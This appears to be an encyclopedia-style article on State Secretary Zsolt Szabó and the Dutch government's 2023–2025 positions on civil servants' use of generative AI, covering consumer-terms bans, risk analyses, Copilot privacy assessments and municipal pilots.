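# Zsolt Szabó and the Dutch government position on generative AI use

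## The rules and the vision that Szabó inherited

Zsolt Szabó is a Dutch politician and former technology executive who became State Secretary (junior minister) for Kingdom Relations and Digitalisation on 2 July 2024. His portfolio at the interior ministry included government policy on artificial intelligence (AI). On 22 April 2025 he sent parliament a position on the use of generative AI at every level of Dutch government (the 2025 position). Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a user's instructions. The chatbot ChatGPT is the best-known example.

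Szabó's predecessor, Alexandra van Huffelen, issued a cautious provisional position for central government in December 2023. A month later, she and two fellow ministers published a much broader vision of what generative AI should do for the Netherlands. Szabó inherited both the rule and a list of promises to improve on it, so his own position is hard to understand without these two documents.

### An IT executive with a coordinating job

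Szabó came from the industry that sells IT to the government. According to his official CV, *Zsolt Szabó*, he studied political science and worked for twelve years at the consultancy CMG. From 2003 to 2006 he was an MP for the VVD, a liberal party, and its spokesperson on digitalisation. He then spent seventeen years at the IT company Capgemini, where he was a vice president working on digital services. Gemeente.nu, a news site for municipalities, calls Capgemini a leading supplier of government IT. It also reports that Szabó immediately gave up his VVD membership when the PVV, the far-right party of Geert Wilders, asked him to become State Secretary.

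At his hearing in parliament on 20 June 2024, Szabó named AI as one of his top priorities. He wanted to centralise AI policy so that local and regional policies would not conflict and ministries would not each have their own, as Kroet reported in *Incoming Dutch far-right digital minister to prioritise AI*. He also promised to examine early on how the government uses AI in sensitive areas such as social security. The childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used biased systems to judge families' eligibility, was the background to that promise. "Fundamental rights should never be compromised because of the use of algorithms," he said. But he also told the hearing that AI would spread to every part of digital government and that the state could not avoid using it.

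The plan to centralise had an obvious problem because Szabó, like Van Huffelen before him, had only a coordinating role and could not give orders to other ministries, as Gemeente.nu pointed out. Corien Prins, chair of the government's scientific advisory council (the WRR), told the site that everyone except the big technology companies would lose if Szabó's colleagues took coordination to mean only keeping each other informed.

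Szabó held the post for less than a year. On 23 April 2025, the day after he sent out the 2025 position, he appeared before the digital affairs committee as State Secretary (Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2025). By 30 June, Van Marum was answering the same committee as State Secretary, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2025). So Szabó left at some point in the ten weeks between, and other people had to carry out most of what he had announced.

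### The provisional position of December 2023

The first Dutch rule on generative AI in government originated in a question from Van Weerdenburg, a PVV member of parliament, who asked in March 2023 whether the technology could relieve staff shortages. Van Huffelen ordered a quick scan at eight central government organisations, including the defence ministry, the tax authority and the public works agency. She reported the results on 11 December 2023 in Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023) (BZK is the interior ministry). The scan found that many civil servants were already experimenting with tools such as ChatGPT. They expected to work faster and serve the public better, but worried about privacy and copyright, and their organisations wanted guidelines. Van Huffelen drew no firm conclusion about staff shortages, and she acknowledged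 that the eight organisations, which had volunteered, were a small sample.

Officials had meanwhile drafted a rule, starting from the European Commission's guidelines for its own staff, and asked for two outside opinions on it.

One came from the state's lawyers. In the Landsadvocaat's *Gebruik generatieve AI-tools* (2023), dated 10 October, they found nothing in the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, that fundamentally rules out generative AI. The trouble lay in the details. In most cases a civil servant would have no legal basis for typing personal data into such a tool. Nobody outside the companies knew which copyrighted works had gone into the models, no Dutch court had yet ruled on the practice of scraping the web for training data, and suppliers' standard terms excluded almost all liability. The lawyers offered three recommendations in descending order of strictness:

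1. Do not use online tools until regulators give guidance or new rules arrive.
2. Otherwise, allow them only under strict conditions that make it technically and organisationally impossible to enter personal or confidential data.
3. At the very least, allow only specific tools that exclude the legal risks.

They had worked at short notice and had looked only at office tasks such as searching for information or polishing a text. They left open whether an official may use generative AI to make a formal decision about a citizen or to investigate a crime.

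The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, answered a day later and was blunter. The officials' draft would "advise against" online generative AI unless suppliers complied with the law. In its letter, *Concept-standpunt gebruik online generatieve AI Rijksoverheid* (2023), the regulator objected that this wording seemed to leave ministries free to ignore the advice. It said the interior ministry had the power to bind central government and should use it to state that such use is not allowed. It also wanted the rule to cover experiments and models that run on the government's own servers, and asked why local government should be exempt when the same worries applied there. In one of its examples, a personnel officer asks a chatbot to summarise the strengths and weaknesses of job applicants and gets neutral-sounding answers that carry the prejudices of the training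 data. An applicant would have very little evidence with which to challenge the result.

Several ministries, by contrast, asked for room to experiment and for exceptions for certain purposes, according to the internal decision note, Ministerie van BZK's *Nota StassBZK inz. Kamerbrief Voorlopig standpunt voor Rijksorganisaties* (2023), and the officials included both requests in the letter.

What came out was a compromise. The provisional position covered all generative AI, in core public tasks as well as office work, in pilots, and in work that outside firms did for central government. It left room for justified exceptions in fields such as national security, defence and criminal investigation. Before using any tool, an organisation had to meet the following conditions:

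- For each separate case, it carried out a DPIA or a pre-scan for one. A DPIA (data protection impact assessment) is a study of privacy risks that EU law requires before some kinds of processing of personal data.
- It also carried out an algorithm assessment such as the IAMA, a Dutch method for examining an algorithm's effects on human rights before anyone uses it. Between them the two studies had to identify the risks and the measures against them.
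- It put the results to its chief information officer and its data protection officer for advice. Van Huffelen asked for their advice only, not for their approval.
- If it had a contract with the supplier, the tool also had to meet the government's general conditions for IT contracts and any overriding purchasing conditions of the ministry concerned.
- It informed its staff about responsible use, through training or guidelines.

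The same requirements applied to open-source tools, which Van Huffelen preferred for the sake of transparency.

The best-known part of the provisional position concerned "uncontracted" tools, such as ChatGPT, Google's Bard and the image generator Midjourney. Anyone can use these online under the supplier's standard consumer terms, without a negotiated contract. Van Huffelen reasoned that without such a contract, the government cannot agree with the supplier what happens to the data its staff type in, and it gets no guarantees about where the training data came from. She wrote that these tools generally do not demonstrably comply with privacy and copyright law. Central government organisations could therefore in principle not use them where there was a risk of breaking the law, unless both supplier and user demonstrably complied.

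Van Huffelen said the position was not a ban, because it only repeated existing law and set limits on the use of the technology without forbidding it. That was accurate, but anyone who wanted to use a tool had to prove that the use was lawful, and she had just said that this generally could not be proved for the popular tools. In effect, an ordinary civil servant could not use a free ChatGPT account for work. The rule was closest in substance to the third and mildest of the lawyers' recommendations, but it used the regulator's "not allowed" where the draft had "advise against".

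The position was also meant to be temporary, and Van Huffelen promised to review it at the end of 2024. She announced a guide, an inventory of what organisations were already doing, talks with suppliers and tighter purchasing conditions. She also promised talks with local government about a shared position.

### The 2024 vision

On 18 January 2024, Van Huffelen and the ministers of economic affairs and education sent parliament the *Overheidsbrede visie Generatieve AI*. Parliament had asked for such a document in April 2023. The document covers all of society, from schools to military security, and is based on four principles.

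The first principle is that people develop and use generative AI safely, which means limiting deliberate misuse, accidents and wider disruption. The second is justice, which covers lawfulness, equal opportunity, non-discrimination and transparency. The cabinet also promised to set conditions on the origin of training data when the government buys AI. The third is that generative AI serves human wellbeing and autonomy, and the cabinet warned that replacing some kinds of human contact with automated processes may be undesirable. The fourth is that the technology contributes to sustainability and prosperity, and the government said it would not use generative AI that does great damage to people and the planet.

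In the covering letter, Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024), the ministers named transparency, privacy, autonomy and non-discrimination as public values that irresponsible use could put under pressure. Such values can conflict. Open-source models, for instance, are easier to inspect, but users can also remove their safeguards more easily. The cabinet wrote that transparency must not come at the expense of safety, but it left most other trade-offs to later decisions.

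The cabinet relied for its legal basis on the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence, on which negotiators had reached a political agreement in December 2023. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits some practices, sets heavy requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and requires chatbot suppliers to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. Makers of large general-purpose models must also share technical documentation with companies that build on those models. The Act entered into force in August 2024, a month after Szabó took office.

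The cabinet sorted its plans into six groups: cooperation, monitoring developments, making and applying law, building knowledge and skills, innovation, and supervision. Many concerned the government's own conduct. The guide would set out what civil servants could and could not do with generative AI, and the interior ministry would adapt it for local government. The cabinet also planned training, pilots in public services, purchasing conditions for generative AI, a national test facility, and a team of engineers to build tools for checking AI systems. It backed GPT-NL, an open Dutch language model, with €13.5 million.

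In practice, the vision left the provisional position almost unchanged. It dropped the words "in principle" from the rule on uncontracted tools but kept the exception for tools that demonstrably comply.

The ministers acknowledged that some of the new plans had no funding and left the decision on those to the next cabinet, in which Szabó served. They also promised parliament a progress report by the end of 2024 that would assess whether new actions or policy were needed.

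### What Szabó reported in December 2024

Szabó delivered the report on 18 December 2024 in a long letter that also covered children's screen time and age checks for online gambling (Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024)). He went through the six groups in order. The table compares his main reports with the January timetable. The verdicts "late" and "changed" come from that comparison and are not his words.

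| Plan in the 2024 vision | Timetable | Szabó's report |
|---|---|---|
| Public dialogue about AI | Ongoing | Under way: the Netherlands AI Coalition, a public-private network, used its national AI course to start a debate |
| Pilots in public services | 2024–2026 | Under way: officials worked on a funding application for three pilots |
| Explore joining a European consortium for language technology | 2023–2024 | Done: the economics ministry had taken part since January 2024 |
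| Government-wide monitor of generative AI | 2023–2025 | Under way: the research organisation TNO would finish before the summer of 2025 |
| Advice from the Social and Economic Council on AI and work | 2024–2026 | Under way: he expected it in the first part of 2025 |
| Research into sustainability | 2024 | Late: Utrecht University would finish in 2025 |
| Preparation for the AI Act | 2024–2027 | Under way: an information tour, a trial of a supervised test environment and a seat on the EU's AI Board |
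| Guide for civil servants | 2023–2024 | Late and changed: a version for all levels of government would follow in early 2025 |
| Training for civil servants | 2024 | Done: the government's digital academy ran a course |
| National AI test facility | 2024–2025 | Changed: three scenarios, from using existing resources to building a Dutch "AI factory", with more news in early 2025 |
| Language model trained on open government information | 2023–2024 | Done: the Open State Foundation delivered it in spring 2024 |
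| Supervision of the AI Act | 2024–2027 | Under way: regulators gave their advice in November 2024, and the ministries were preparing a law |

Most of this is reasonable progress for eleven months that included a change of government, but the gaps are more revealing. Szabó did not mention the proposed AI advisory body, the purchasing conditions or the team of engineers, and he did not refer to GPT-NL by name. Work on them may well have continued, but parliament could not tell from the letter. He also did not really answer whether new policy was necessary. He wrote that the cabinet would link its AI plans to the Digitalisation strategy, which he was then drafting for all levels of government jointly and expected to send in April 2025. An annex to the letter, *Moties en toezeggingen afgedaan met Verzamelbrief Digitalisering* (2024), nonetheless lists the promised progress report as settled.

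The delay to the guide and the revised position mattered most to civil servants. Van Huffelen had scheduled the review for the end of 2024, but Szabó moved it to early 2025 because he was now writing both documents with local government. This fits what he had said about centralisation at his hearing. The data protection authority had hinted at such an approach in 2023, when it asked why the rule should stop at central government. Until the revision, the provisional position stayed in place for ministries and their agencies. It had never applied to municipalities, provinces or water boards.

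## What the April 2025 position allows and forbids

Ministerie van BZK's three-page *Overheidsbreed standpunt voor de inzet van generatieve AI*, which Szabó sent to parliament on 22 April 2025, allows government organisations at every level to buy, build or use generative AI if they meet five conditions. Its one outright prohibition is that no civil servant may use a generative AI tool under a supplier's consumer terms.

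### How the text was made

Complaints from government organisations prompted the revision. Szabó wrote in the covering letter from Ministerie van BZK that they found the 2023 rule unclear on some points and often too restrictive. Parliament later asked which parts had been too strict. Szabó's successor replied on 29 August, in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2025), that organisations had often read the rule as a general ban on generative AI, which Van Huffelen had said it was not. They had also considered the DPIA and the IAMA very burdensome for tools with little impact, and felt that these assessments held them back whenever they considered such a tool.

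The interior ministry first collected comments from other ministries, then worked on the text with the umbrella organisations of the municipalities (VNG), the provinces (IPO) and the water boards (UvW). Ministerie van BZK's *Beslisnota Overheidsbreed standpunt inzet generatieve AI* (2025), a note in which officials advised Szabó to send the text to parliament, lists the approvals. The joint policy council for digital government approved the text on 11 February, and central government's chief information officers approved it without debate on 19 February. VNG and IPO also agreed, and a committee of the water boards followed on 7 March. The note is dated 5 March, so the officials evidently expected the committee to agree.

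That committee's agenda included a draft dated 30 January, Ministerie van BZK's *Het overheidsbrede standpunt voor de inzet van generatieve AI* (2025). The final text is nearly identical and has the same date. The most substantial change concerns open source. The draft stated a preference for an open-source application or model. Under the final version, organisations should preferably use open models and, where possible, open-source applications, or work towards doing so. Officials explained in the decision note that this leaves room for developers who want to meet this preference over the coming years.

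The August answers help explain the new wording. A model can count as open if its makers disclose the training data or release its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A ministry could therefore follow the preference by using an open model inside a closed product. The guide Szabó published with the position still uses the draft's wording.

The draft required an organisation that buys generative AI to make agreements with the supplier about its data. The final text also adds "and/or business terms", which seems to let the organisation rely on the supplier's standard business contract, provided that the contract covers the right topics. That is probably the only realistic option for a small municipality with no bargaining power against Microsoft.

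### The five conditions

An organisation may buy, develop or use generative AI when it meets all of these conditions:

1. The use complies with existing law, such as the GDPR, the AI Act and the constitution.
2. The organisation has made sufficiently clear what purpose the use serves.
3. It has analysed the risks of the specific application, with input from as diverse a group of experts as possible. The Algorithm Framework, the ministry's online collection of rules and assessment tools, helps it to choose a method. The drafters suggest five questions, partly borrowed from the provinces' advice on ChatGPT:
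   - What important problem does the technology solve that nothing else can solve?
   - Are the basics in order, such as staff who understand AI, clear responsibilities and well-kept information?
   - Has the organisation looked at alternatives with less impact?
   - Does it have a plan for dealing with the technology's limitations?
   - Does it have an exit strategy, so that it can stop quickly if problems arise?
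4. The use fits the organisation's own policy, and the right people take part in the decision.
5. When it buys a model or application, it has made agreements with the supplier. Important topics are data sharing, how long the supplier keeps data, and whether the supplier may retrain its models on what users type in.

Compliance with the law is arguably the hardest condition to meet in full. The guide, *Verantwoorde inzet van generatieve AI*, warns that many models probably do not comply with privacy law, because their makers probably scraped personal data from the web. It also warns that the training data very likely include copyrighted work. Taken literally, the condition would rule out most of the well-known models, but the government interprets it less strictly. On copyright, Szabó's successor followed the state's lawyers, who had concluded that using such models is not unlawful by definition.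 He advised buyers to have the supplier declare in the contract that its training data infringe no copyright. There is no comparable answer to the privacy problem, and the guide notes only that no European court had yet ruled on it.

The question about necessity is also much stricter as written than it can be in practice. A chatbot that tidies up emails would fail it because it does not solve an important problem that people could not solve without it. The drafters called these questions important to consider but did not make them requirements.

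The position covers individual use, projects and pilots, for every type of work. It also covers outside firms that use generative AI in their services to government. A consultant who writes a report for a province is therefore subject to the same rules in theory, but in practice they apply only through the contract. According to the Tweede Kamer answers, the government was still working on purchasing conditions in August 2025.

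The government also prefers open models, with the same proviso about safety as in the 2024 vision. It recommends applications that Europeans have developed and manage, because some others handle Dutch poorly and because it wants to avoid depending on countries outside the EU. Officials classed both preferences as optional in the decision note, so government bodies can still choose American products. In May 2026, El Boujdaini and Neijenhuis asked ministers about a report that the benefits agency UWV was dropping the European chatbot Le Chat for a pilot with Microsoft Copilot (*Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026).

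Organisations had until the end of 2025 to comply. Officials gave that deadline in the decision note, but neither the position nor Szabó's letter mentions it. A municipality that read only the position would have assumed it applied at once.

### What the guide adds

The guide turns the conditions into a procedure. An organisation starts by defining a problem, so that it does not buy a tool and then look for a use. Next it brings together managers, lawyers, ethicists, privacy and security officers, data specialists, developers and buyers. It then assigns responsibilities and analyses the risks before buying the application. If it builds its own, it analyses the risks during development.

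Much of the advice is practical. An organisation should have a fallback plan in case it can no longer use the tool, decide whether to keep a history of users' prompts, and switch off any setting that lets the supplier train on its data. Citizens should know when they are dealing with generative AI and always have the option of talking to a person. The advice also lists everyday uses with relatively little impact, such as brainstorming, simplifying a text, finding information and checking computer code. Even these need an analysis and the responsible manager's approval. The advice describes risk analyses as essential for uses that affect citizens more directly, such as selecting people or supporting decisions about them.

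The guide states that it creates no new obligations and needs no central supervision. It encourages each organisation to write its own version, which may be stricter, for instance if the organisation handles a lot of confidential information. Some passages repeat existing duties. An organisation must carry out a DPIA whenever the GDPR requires one, and at least a pre-scan whenever it processes personal data.

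### A citizen's letter and a free chatbot

The position prohibits generative AI tools under consumer terms, even for individual use, because the government cannot make agreements with their suppliers. A municipal official therefore may not paste a resident's long letter into a free chatbot for a summary. Removing the resident's name would not help, because the prohibition depends on the tool's terms, whatever data is entered. Paying for a personal subscription would not help either, because the guide defines consumer terms by personal use, regardless of price.

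The letter also contains personal data, so the official would need a legal basis under the GDPR to enter it. According to the guide, services without a government contract, such as ChatGPT, store users' input for further training by default, which can cause a data leak.

As an exception, organisations may try out new systems in a controlled environment separate from their real work, as long as they use no sensitive or confidential data. According to the August answers, this usually means a shielded test environment or a stand-alone computer, for example with invented or public data. She could test the chatbot there on an invented letter, but not use it to answer this resident.

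She may use a tool that her organisation has contracted or runs itself, once that tool has met the five conditions, but she should still check the summary. Central government has been building such a tool, a chat service called Vlam. *Vlam in de ai-pan bij rijksambtenaren* (Monterie, 2026) reported in June that ministries expected a broad rollout in the second half of the year.

The position calls only for civil servants to be conscientious in using AI that is hard to avoid, such as the generated summaries that now appear in search results. Szabó's successor was stricter about AI functions that arrive through a software update, saying that the organisation should switch them off if the supplier offers them only under consumer terms.

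The outcome for a ministry official would have been much the same under the 2023 rule, but the prohibition was new for the municipal official.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a harder case. This assistant, built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, writes and summarises text and can search an organisation's internal files. Organisations can get it under a proper contract, so the prohibition on consumer terms does not apply. According to the August answers, a contracted version is in principle in line with the position, although its models are neither open source nor European.

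Yet SLM Rijk, the justice ministry team that deals with Microsoft, Google and Amazon for central government, had advised against using Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its memo of 18 December 2024, *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA*, reported that a DPIA had found four high risks, mainly because Microsoft was not open enough about what it does with personal data. As a result, people could not fully exercise their right to see their data, and organisations could not guarantee that the data were accurate. Organisations also had too little control over the data that Microsoft said it needed to run the service. Microsoft had not yet made any concrete commitments, and SLM Rijk concluded that organisations could not yet use Copilot lawfully. Existing pilots could continue if they stayed manageable, for instance by excluding high-risk uses and tasks aimed at processing personal data.

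Some of the risk comes from the buyer's own access settings. IBD (2025), the municipalities' information security service, warned that Copilot can reach poorly protected documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, even when the user should not have access to them. An organisation that has neglected access rights for years may discover the problem only when Copilot shows a user something confidential, such as a personnel file.

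The advice has since changed. In September 2025 the consultancy Privacy Company reassessed Copilot for SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. Its *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reports that Microsoft had reduced the four high risks, counts two medium and nine low ones, and calls the result "amber lights". That study covers only paid education licences, but Microsoft (2025) announced on the same day that both SLM and SURF now advised responsible adoption. Most recently, on 27 May 2026, Kimmijser's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (2026) reported that a new reassessment had left this advice unchanged. The remaining medium risks are inaccurate output and Microsoft's storage of diagnostic data for up to 18 months. Kimmijser leads Microsoft's public sector business and obviously wants to sell Copilot, so his summary is no substitute for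 the assessment itself, but the advice does seem to have moved towards adoption.

An organisation that wants Copilot today can therefore probably have it, but it must state a purpose, analyse the risks of its own intended use, and check its contract terms on retention and retraining. SLM Rijk also told buyers to clean up access rights and train staff to spot wrong answers. According to the August answers, organisations should also weigh Dutch and European digital autonomy in their choice, though they may still choose Microsoft.

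### Did the new position loosen the safeguards?

Officials and ministers described the change differently. In the decision note of March 2025, officials told Szabó that the new text gave more room for innovation, for example by putting less emphasis on specific risk analyses. When MPs asked in August why risk analyses now received less emphasis, his successor denied this. He wrote that organisations still had to carry them out but had more freedom in how to do so.

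| | Provisional position of 2023 | 2025 position |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Central government and its contractors | All levels of government and their contractors |
| Security, defence and criminal investigation | Room for justified exceptions | No exception in the text |
| Risk studies | A DPIA or pre-scan and an algorithm assessment such as the IAMA, for each case | A risk analysis by a method of the organisation's choice, plus a DPIA or pre-scan where privacy rules require it |
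| Internal advice | Chief information officer and data protection officer | "The right roles" |
| Supplier contracts | General government conditions for IT | Agreements on matters such as data sharing, retention and retraining |
| Tools under consumer terms | Not allowed where there was a risk of breaking the law, unless supplier and user demonstrably complied | Not allowed, except to explore new systems in a controlled test environment |

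The two descriptions are compatible up to a point, because the officials wrote about specific analyses and the successor about analyses in general. But his answer slightly oversimplifies. According to the guide, an organisation may even use its own assessment method, and the position sets no minimum standard for it. Under the 2023 rule, a ministry with a chatbot that explains benefit rules without asking visitors who they are had to study the chatbot's effects in an algorithm assessment, as well as its privacy risks. Now the ministry's own short checklist might be enough, unless the AI Act or another law requires more. After organisations complained that the prescribed studies were too heavy, the government made them optional where the law allowed, which loosened the rules for central government.

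It is less certain how much protection this removed, because the prescribed method did not suit every tool. Alongside its DPIA on Copilot, SLM Rijk had started a FRAIA (the English name for the IAMA), but halted it because the method turned out to be less suitable for a general-purpose system. Requiring the IAMA for such tools might have produced a lot of paperwork and little insight.

The position is stricter than its predecessor on other points. Showing that a free tool complies with the law no longer exempts it from the prohibition, although according to the guide, the government may lift the prohibition if suppliers start to meet the legal requirements. Municipalities, provinces and water boards now have the same rule as the ministries.

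### No revision so far

Szabó wrote that organisations would have to test the position in practice, and the position allows for changes when new insights require them. There is no sign that the government has changed it. Instead, the government has issued further guidance alongside it, such as Ministerie van BZK's *GenAI compliance FAQ* (2026), which explains the AI Act's duties for generative AI. In October, Hartholt reported in *Ook ChatGPT-gesprekken van ambtenaren kunnen openbaar worden via Woo* (2026) that officials may have to disclose their chatbot conversations under the freedom of information act, and that government bodies still lacked practical guidelines on this.

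The ban on using generative AI under consumer terms was still in force in November 2026, when the newspaper de Volkskrant found that civil servants had broken it while writing letters and answers to parliament. Health ministry staff had used the free version of ChatGPT with their managers' knowledge, according to Skipr's *VWS-medewerkers gebruikten gratis AI-tool voor Kamervragen* (2026).

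## Pilots, productivity and use in practice

By June 2025, researchers had found 81 generative AI applications in Dutch government, most of them outside the ministries. Szabó wrote in April 2025 that organisations had not yet evaluated the effects of most of their experiments with generative AI. He therefore had little evidence for or against a consultancy's claim that the technology could save up to €20 billion of public money.

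### Pilots in central government

In the December 2024 progress letter from the Ministry of the Interior (BZK), Szabó named three pilots for which officials were seeking money. One was a language model for Frisian. In another, UWV and the SVB, which pays state pensions and child benefit, would use generative AI to make their services more inclusive. The third was an open Dutch language model for public services, with help from the Netherlands Forensic Institute. All three were still plans, and Szabó expected organisations to carry them out over the following years.

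Two months earlier, auditors had asked 70 central government organisations about all types of AI, not only generative AI, for the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) report *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). The organisations listed 433 systems that they used or had used. Of these, 167 were experiments and 120 were in use, according to the full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. About 88% of the organisations used no more than three systems, and only 5% of the systems were in the Algorithm Register. For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. These figures suggest that most of central government had little experience with AI when Szabó took over.

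*Overheidsbrede Monitor Generatieve AI* (Hoekstra, Bruijne and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation TNO, describes one of the more ambitious pilots, an assistant that helps National Archives staff answer the public's questions about history. It combines an open model from the French company Mistral with knowledge graphs, networks of linked facts drawn from the archives. Only staff will have access, because old documents contain racist language and misinformation that a resident could come across by accident.

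The team chose an open European model, the type preferred in the 2025 position, but it found few good European or Dutch models, which affected the quality of the answers. A shortage of graphics cards also slowed the work. In mid-2025 the assistant was still in development, and the team had not yet carried out its planned privacy and human rights assessments.

Many other central government organisations were trying out generative AI for policy documents and public communication. Szabó's successor told parliament in August 2025 that they generally did so in closed test environments and did not intend to publish the results.

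### Nine examples, all of them local

MPs asked which pilots central government, provinces and municipalities had started since 2024. In the Tweede Kamer answers of August 2025, Szabó's successor wrote that there were too many for one overview and gave nine promising examples, all from municipalities, provinces or regional partnerships. Five were meant to improve services for residents and businesses, and four to make internal work more efficient. The table compares four of the nine, using his answers and, for Gem, the TNO study.

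| Pilot | Purpose | Model and data | Safeguards | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PZH-Assist, province of Zuid-Holland, April 2024 to the end of 2025 | General chatbot for staff, who can upload documents | OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with no training on internal data | Separate environment; no training on conversations | None given |
| Sammie, province of Noord-Brabant, early 2024 | Answers to officials' questions about nitrogen pollution | Provincial data, such as live measurements and maps of protected nature | Document and page number with every answer | Positive evaluation: staff found information faster |
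| Copilot, municipality of Breda, one year from autumn 2024 | Help with documents, data analysis and communication | Microsoft 365 Copilot, based on GPT-4 | None described | None given |
| Gem, a group of municipalities, generative AI pilot from July 2024 | Answers to residents' common questions | A shared library of answers written by municipal staff | Joint DPIA; transfer to a human | Still moving to generative AI in 2025 |

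Parliament heard of an evaluation for only one of the four, Sammie. The pilot lasted three months at most, and the answers contain no figures on time saved. Still, a narrow tool like this is relatively easy to judge, because an official can check the answer against the cited page. Evaluating PZH-Assist or Copilot would require measuring time and quality across dozens of different tasks. Breda also wanted to find out whether Copilot made work more enjoyable, but its trial was still running when parliament received the answers.

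Utrecht and Tilburg founded the partnership behind Gem in 2019, before the current generation of chatbots, and 25 municipalities now take part. Their staff meet one day a week to write answers for the national library, and each municipality can add its own. This works because much of the information is the same everywhere. Applying for a passport in Eindhoven, for example, is much like applying for one in Utrecht.

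A scripted chatbot can only give answers that somebody has written, so it cannot invent a rule. The partnership wants to keep that guarantee with generative AI, and was studying whether the model could work from the scripted answers or draw on the municipalities' websites. The websites would cover many more questions, but they are not always accurate or up to date.

Another of the nine pilots, at WerkSaam Westfriesland, comes closer to decisions about individual people. WerkSaam is a partnership of seven municipalities that helps people who have difficulty finding work. Its assistant records, transcribes and summarises conversations between coaches and clients, and suggests questions and suitable support. Clients have to consent, and the coach remains responsible for the result. According to Hoekstra and colleagues, the developers needed a lot of time to find settings and prompts that produced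 correct summaries. The assistant runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a small group of coaches was testing it in 2025. By then WerkSaam had completed a DPIA but not yet the IAMA, although real clients were already involved.

### The €20 billion claim

In March 2025 the VVD members Erkens and Buijsse asked Szabó about a new report by Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The consultants had concluded that generative AI could save up to €20 billion of public money. They also expected it to yield 255,000 to 465,000 full-time jobs, presumably meaning working time freed for other tasks. Szabó answered on 18 April, four days before the 2025 position.

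Szabó agreed that generative AI could improve services, make work more enjoyable and help with staff shortages. He also accepted that more efficient processes might lead to considerable savings, but he did not adopt the figure of €20 billion and wrote that there was no clear-cut answer to how much the government could save. He also corrected the MPs, who had written that the public sector had 425,000 vacancies. That number was BCG's forecast for 2033.

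His main reservation was that the gains depend on the task. He cited *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of earlier research, as evidence that working with AI can lower productivity in tasks that mainly involve making decisions. He added that investments may take a long time to pay off and that the Court of Audit had warned of tension between productivity and the quality of services. When the MPs asked where generative AI was already raising productivity on a large scale, he replied that this was still hard to quantify.

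This was a sensible answer. Many civil servants decide on permits, benefits and objections, so the reservation about decisions covers a large part of what government does. Even where a tool saves time, the budget shrinks only if the organisation spends less on staff. If BCG is right about the coming shortages, much of the time saved would go to work that nobody is available to do, which would be valuable but would not return €20 billion to the taxpayer.

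Szabó's successor was more direct when MPs asked whether generative AI would help the cabinet meet its target for cutting the cost of the civil service. He wrote that the technology was not a general solution and could even hinder work that depends on context or human judgement.

### How pilots were meant to spread

Szabó wanted to bring the scattered experiments together and expand the most promising ones. One way to do this was the AI and Government platform (Platform AI & Overheid), where organisations share examples and knowledge and can agree to jointly build tools such as chatbots.

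The more ambitious "breakthrough facility" was planned as a central, secure environment where public service organisations, companies, scientists and IT specialists would develop applications until several government bodies could use them. They would also make standard building blocks for new applications. In August 2025 Szabó's successor was still setting up the facility and planned to start work on some applications that autumn. He was also investing in powerful computers on which government bodies could train models, in connection with a proposed AI factory in Groningen.

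The government's innovation budget helped fund experiments. Digitale Overheid (2025) published the results of 19 projects from the 2024 round, not all of them about AI. The projects included Gem, a language model that removes personal data from documents, and three open-source tools for checking AI applications.

The association of municipalities, VNG, was to use a subsidy from the interior ministry to develop Gem, an existing municipal project, further in 2025, together with a chatbot from Montferland and an initiative from Friesland. By then, Gem's partners had found it hard to expand, and they had underestimated the complexity of sharing an organisation and IT systems. They still relied on Tilburg's contracts with a supplier for hosting and development, and had spent two years looking into a better legal structure.

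WerkSaam faced a similar problem. A municipality that shares its tool with others soon needs a helpdesk and people to maintain the software, and one person involved told TNO that a municipality should not want to become a supplier. A central facility could take over that work if it is allowed to serve every level of government. TNO's interviewees pointed out that some existing centres of expertise are allowed to work only for central government.

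### The research institutes' own framework

Fourteen national research institutes were among the first to turn the 2025 position into rules for their own work. They include the statistics office CBS, the public health institute RIVM and the weather institute KNMI. Their directors adopted the RKI-netwerk's *Kader voor waardevolle, verantwoorde en ethische inzet van generatieve AI* (2025) on 26 May, five weeks after Szabó published the position. The institutes moved quickly because they had been drafting the framework with the interior ministry since January.

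The framework's basic rule for generative AI in scientific research is "allowed, provided that". It covers research into generative AI itself and research that uses it as a tool, for instance to summarise texts, write code or generate artificial datasets. Before using it, researchers analyse the risks under eight themes:

- human control and oversight
- technical robustness
- privacy and data governance
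- transparency
- reproducibility
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- environmental and social values
- accountability

The institutes wrote their own method because they found the existing assessments, including the IAMA, often too general and very long. In their view, these assessments hindered research disproportionately, given its relatively low risks. Szabó had stopped prescribing the IAMA because of the same complaint. The freedom to choose another method seems to have worked well here. Reproducibility, for example, is a serious concern for a scientist, whose model may later give a different answer, but matters much less to an official who wants to simplify a letter.

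The framework does not cover high-risk AI under the AI Act. It is not binding, so an institute may choose another method. The RKI-netwerk expects that other low-risk fields may get similar, lighter methods.

### From 8 applications to 81

TNO's monitor of generative AI came out on 3 December 2025, months later than planned. Hoekstra and colleagues had searched public sources, including the Algorithm Register, and sent out a survey between February and June. They also interviewed 20 people, most of them innovation managers.

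| | The 81 applications |
|---|---|
| Organisation | 34 at municipalities, 15 in partnerships, 6 at agencies, 5 at ministries and similar bodies, 4 at provinces, 17 elsewhere |
| Stage | 37 in regular use, 6 on the way there, 29 experiments, 1 idea, 8 unknown |
| Users | 63 for staff, 14 for residents, 2 for both, 1 for businesses, 1 unknown |
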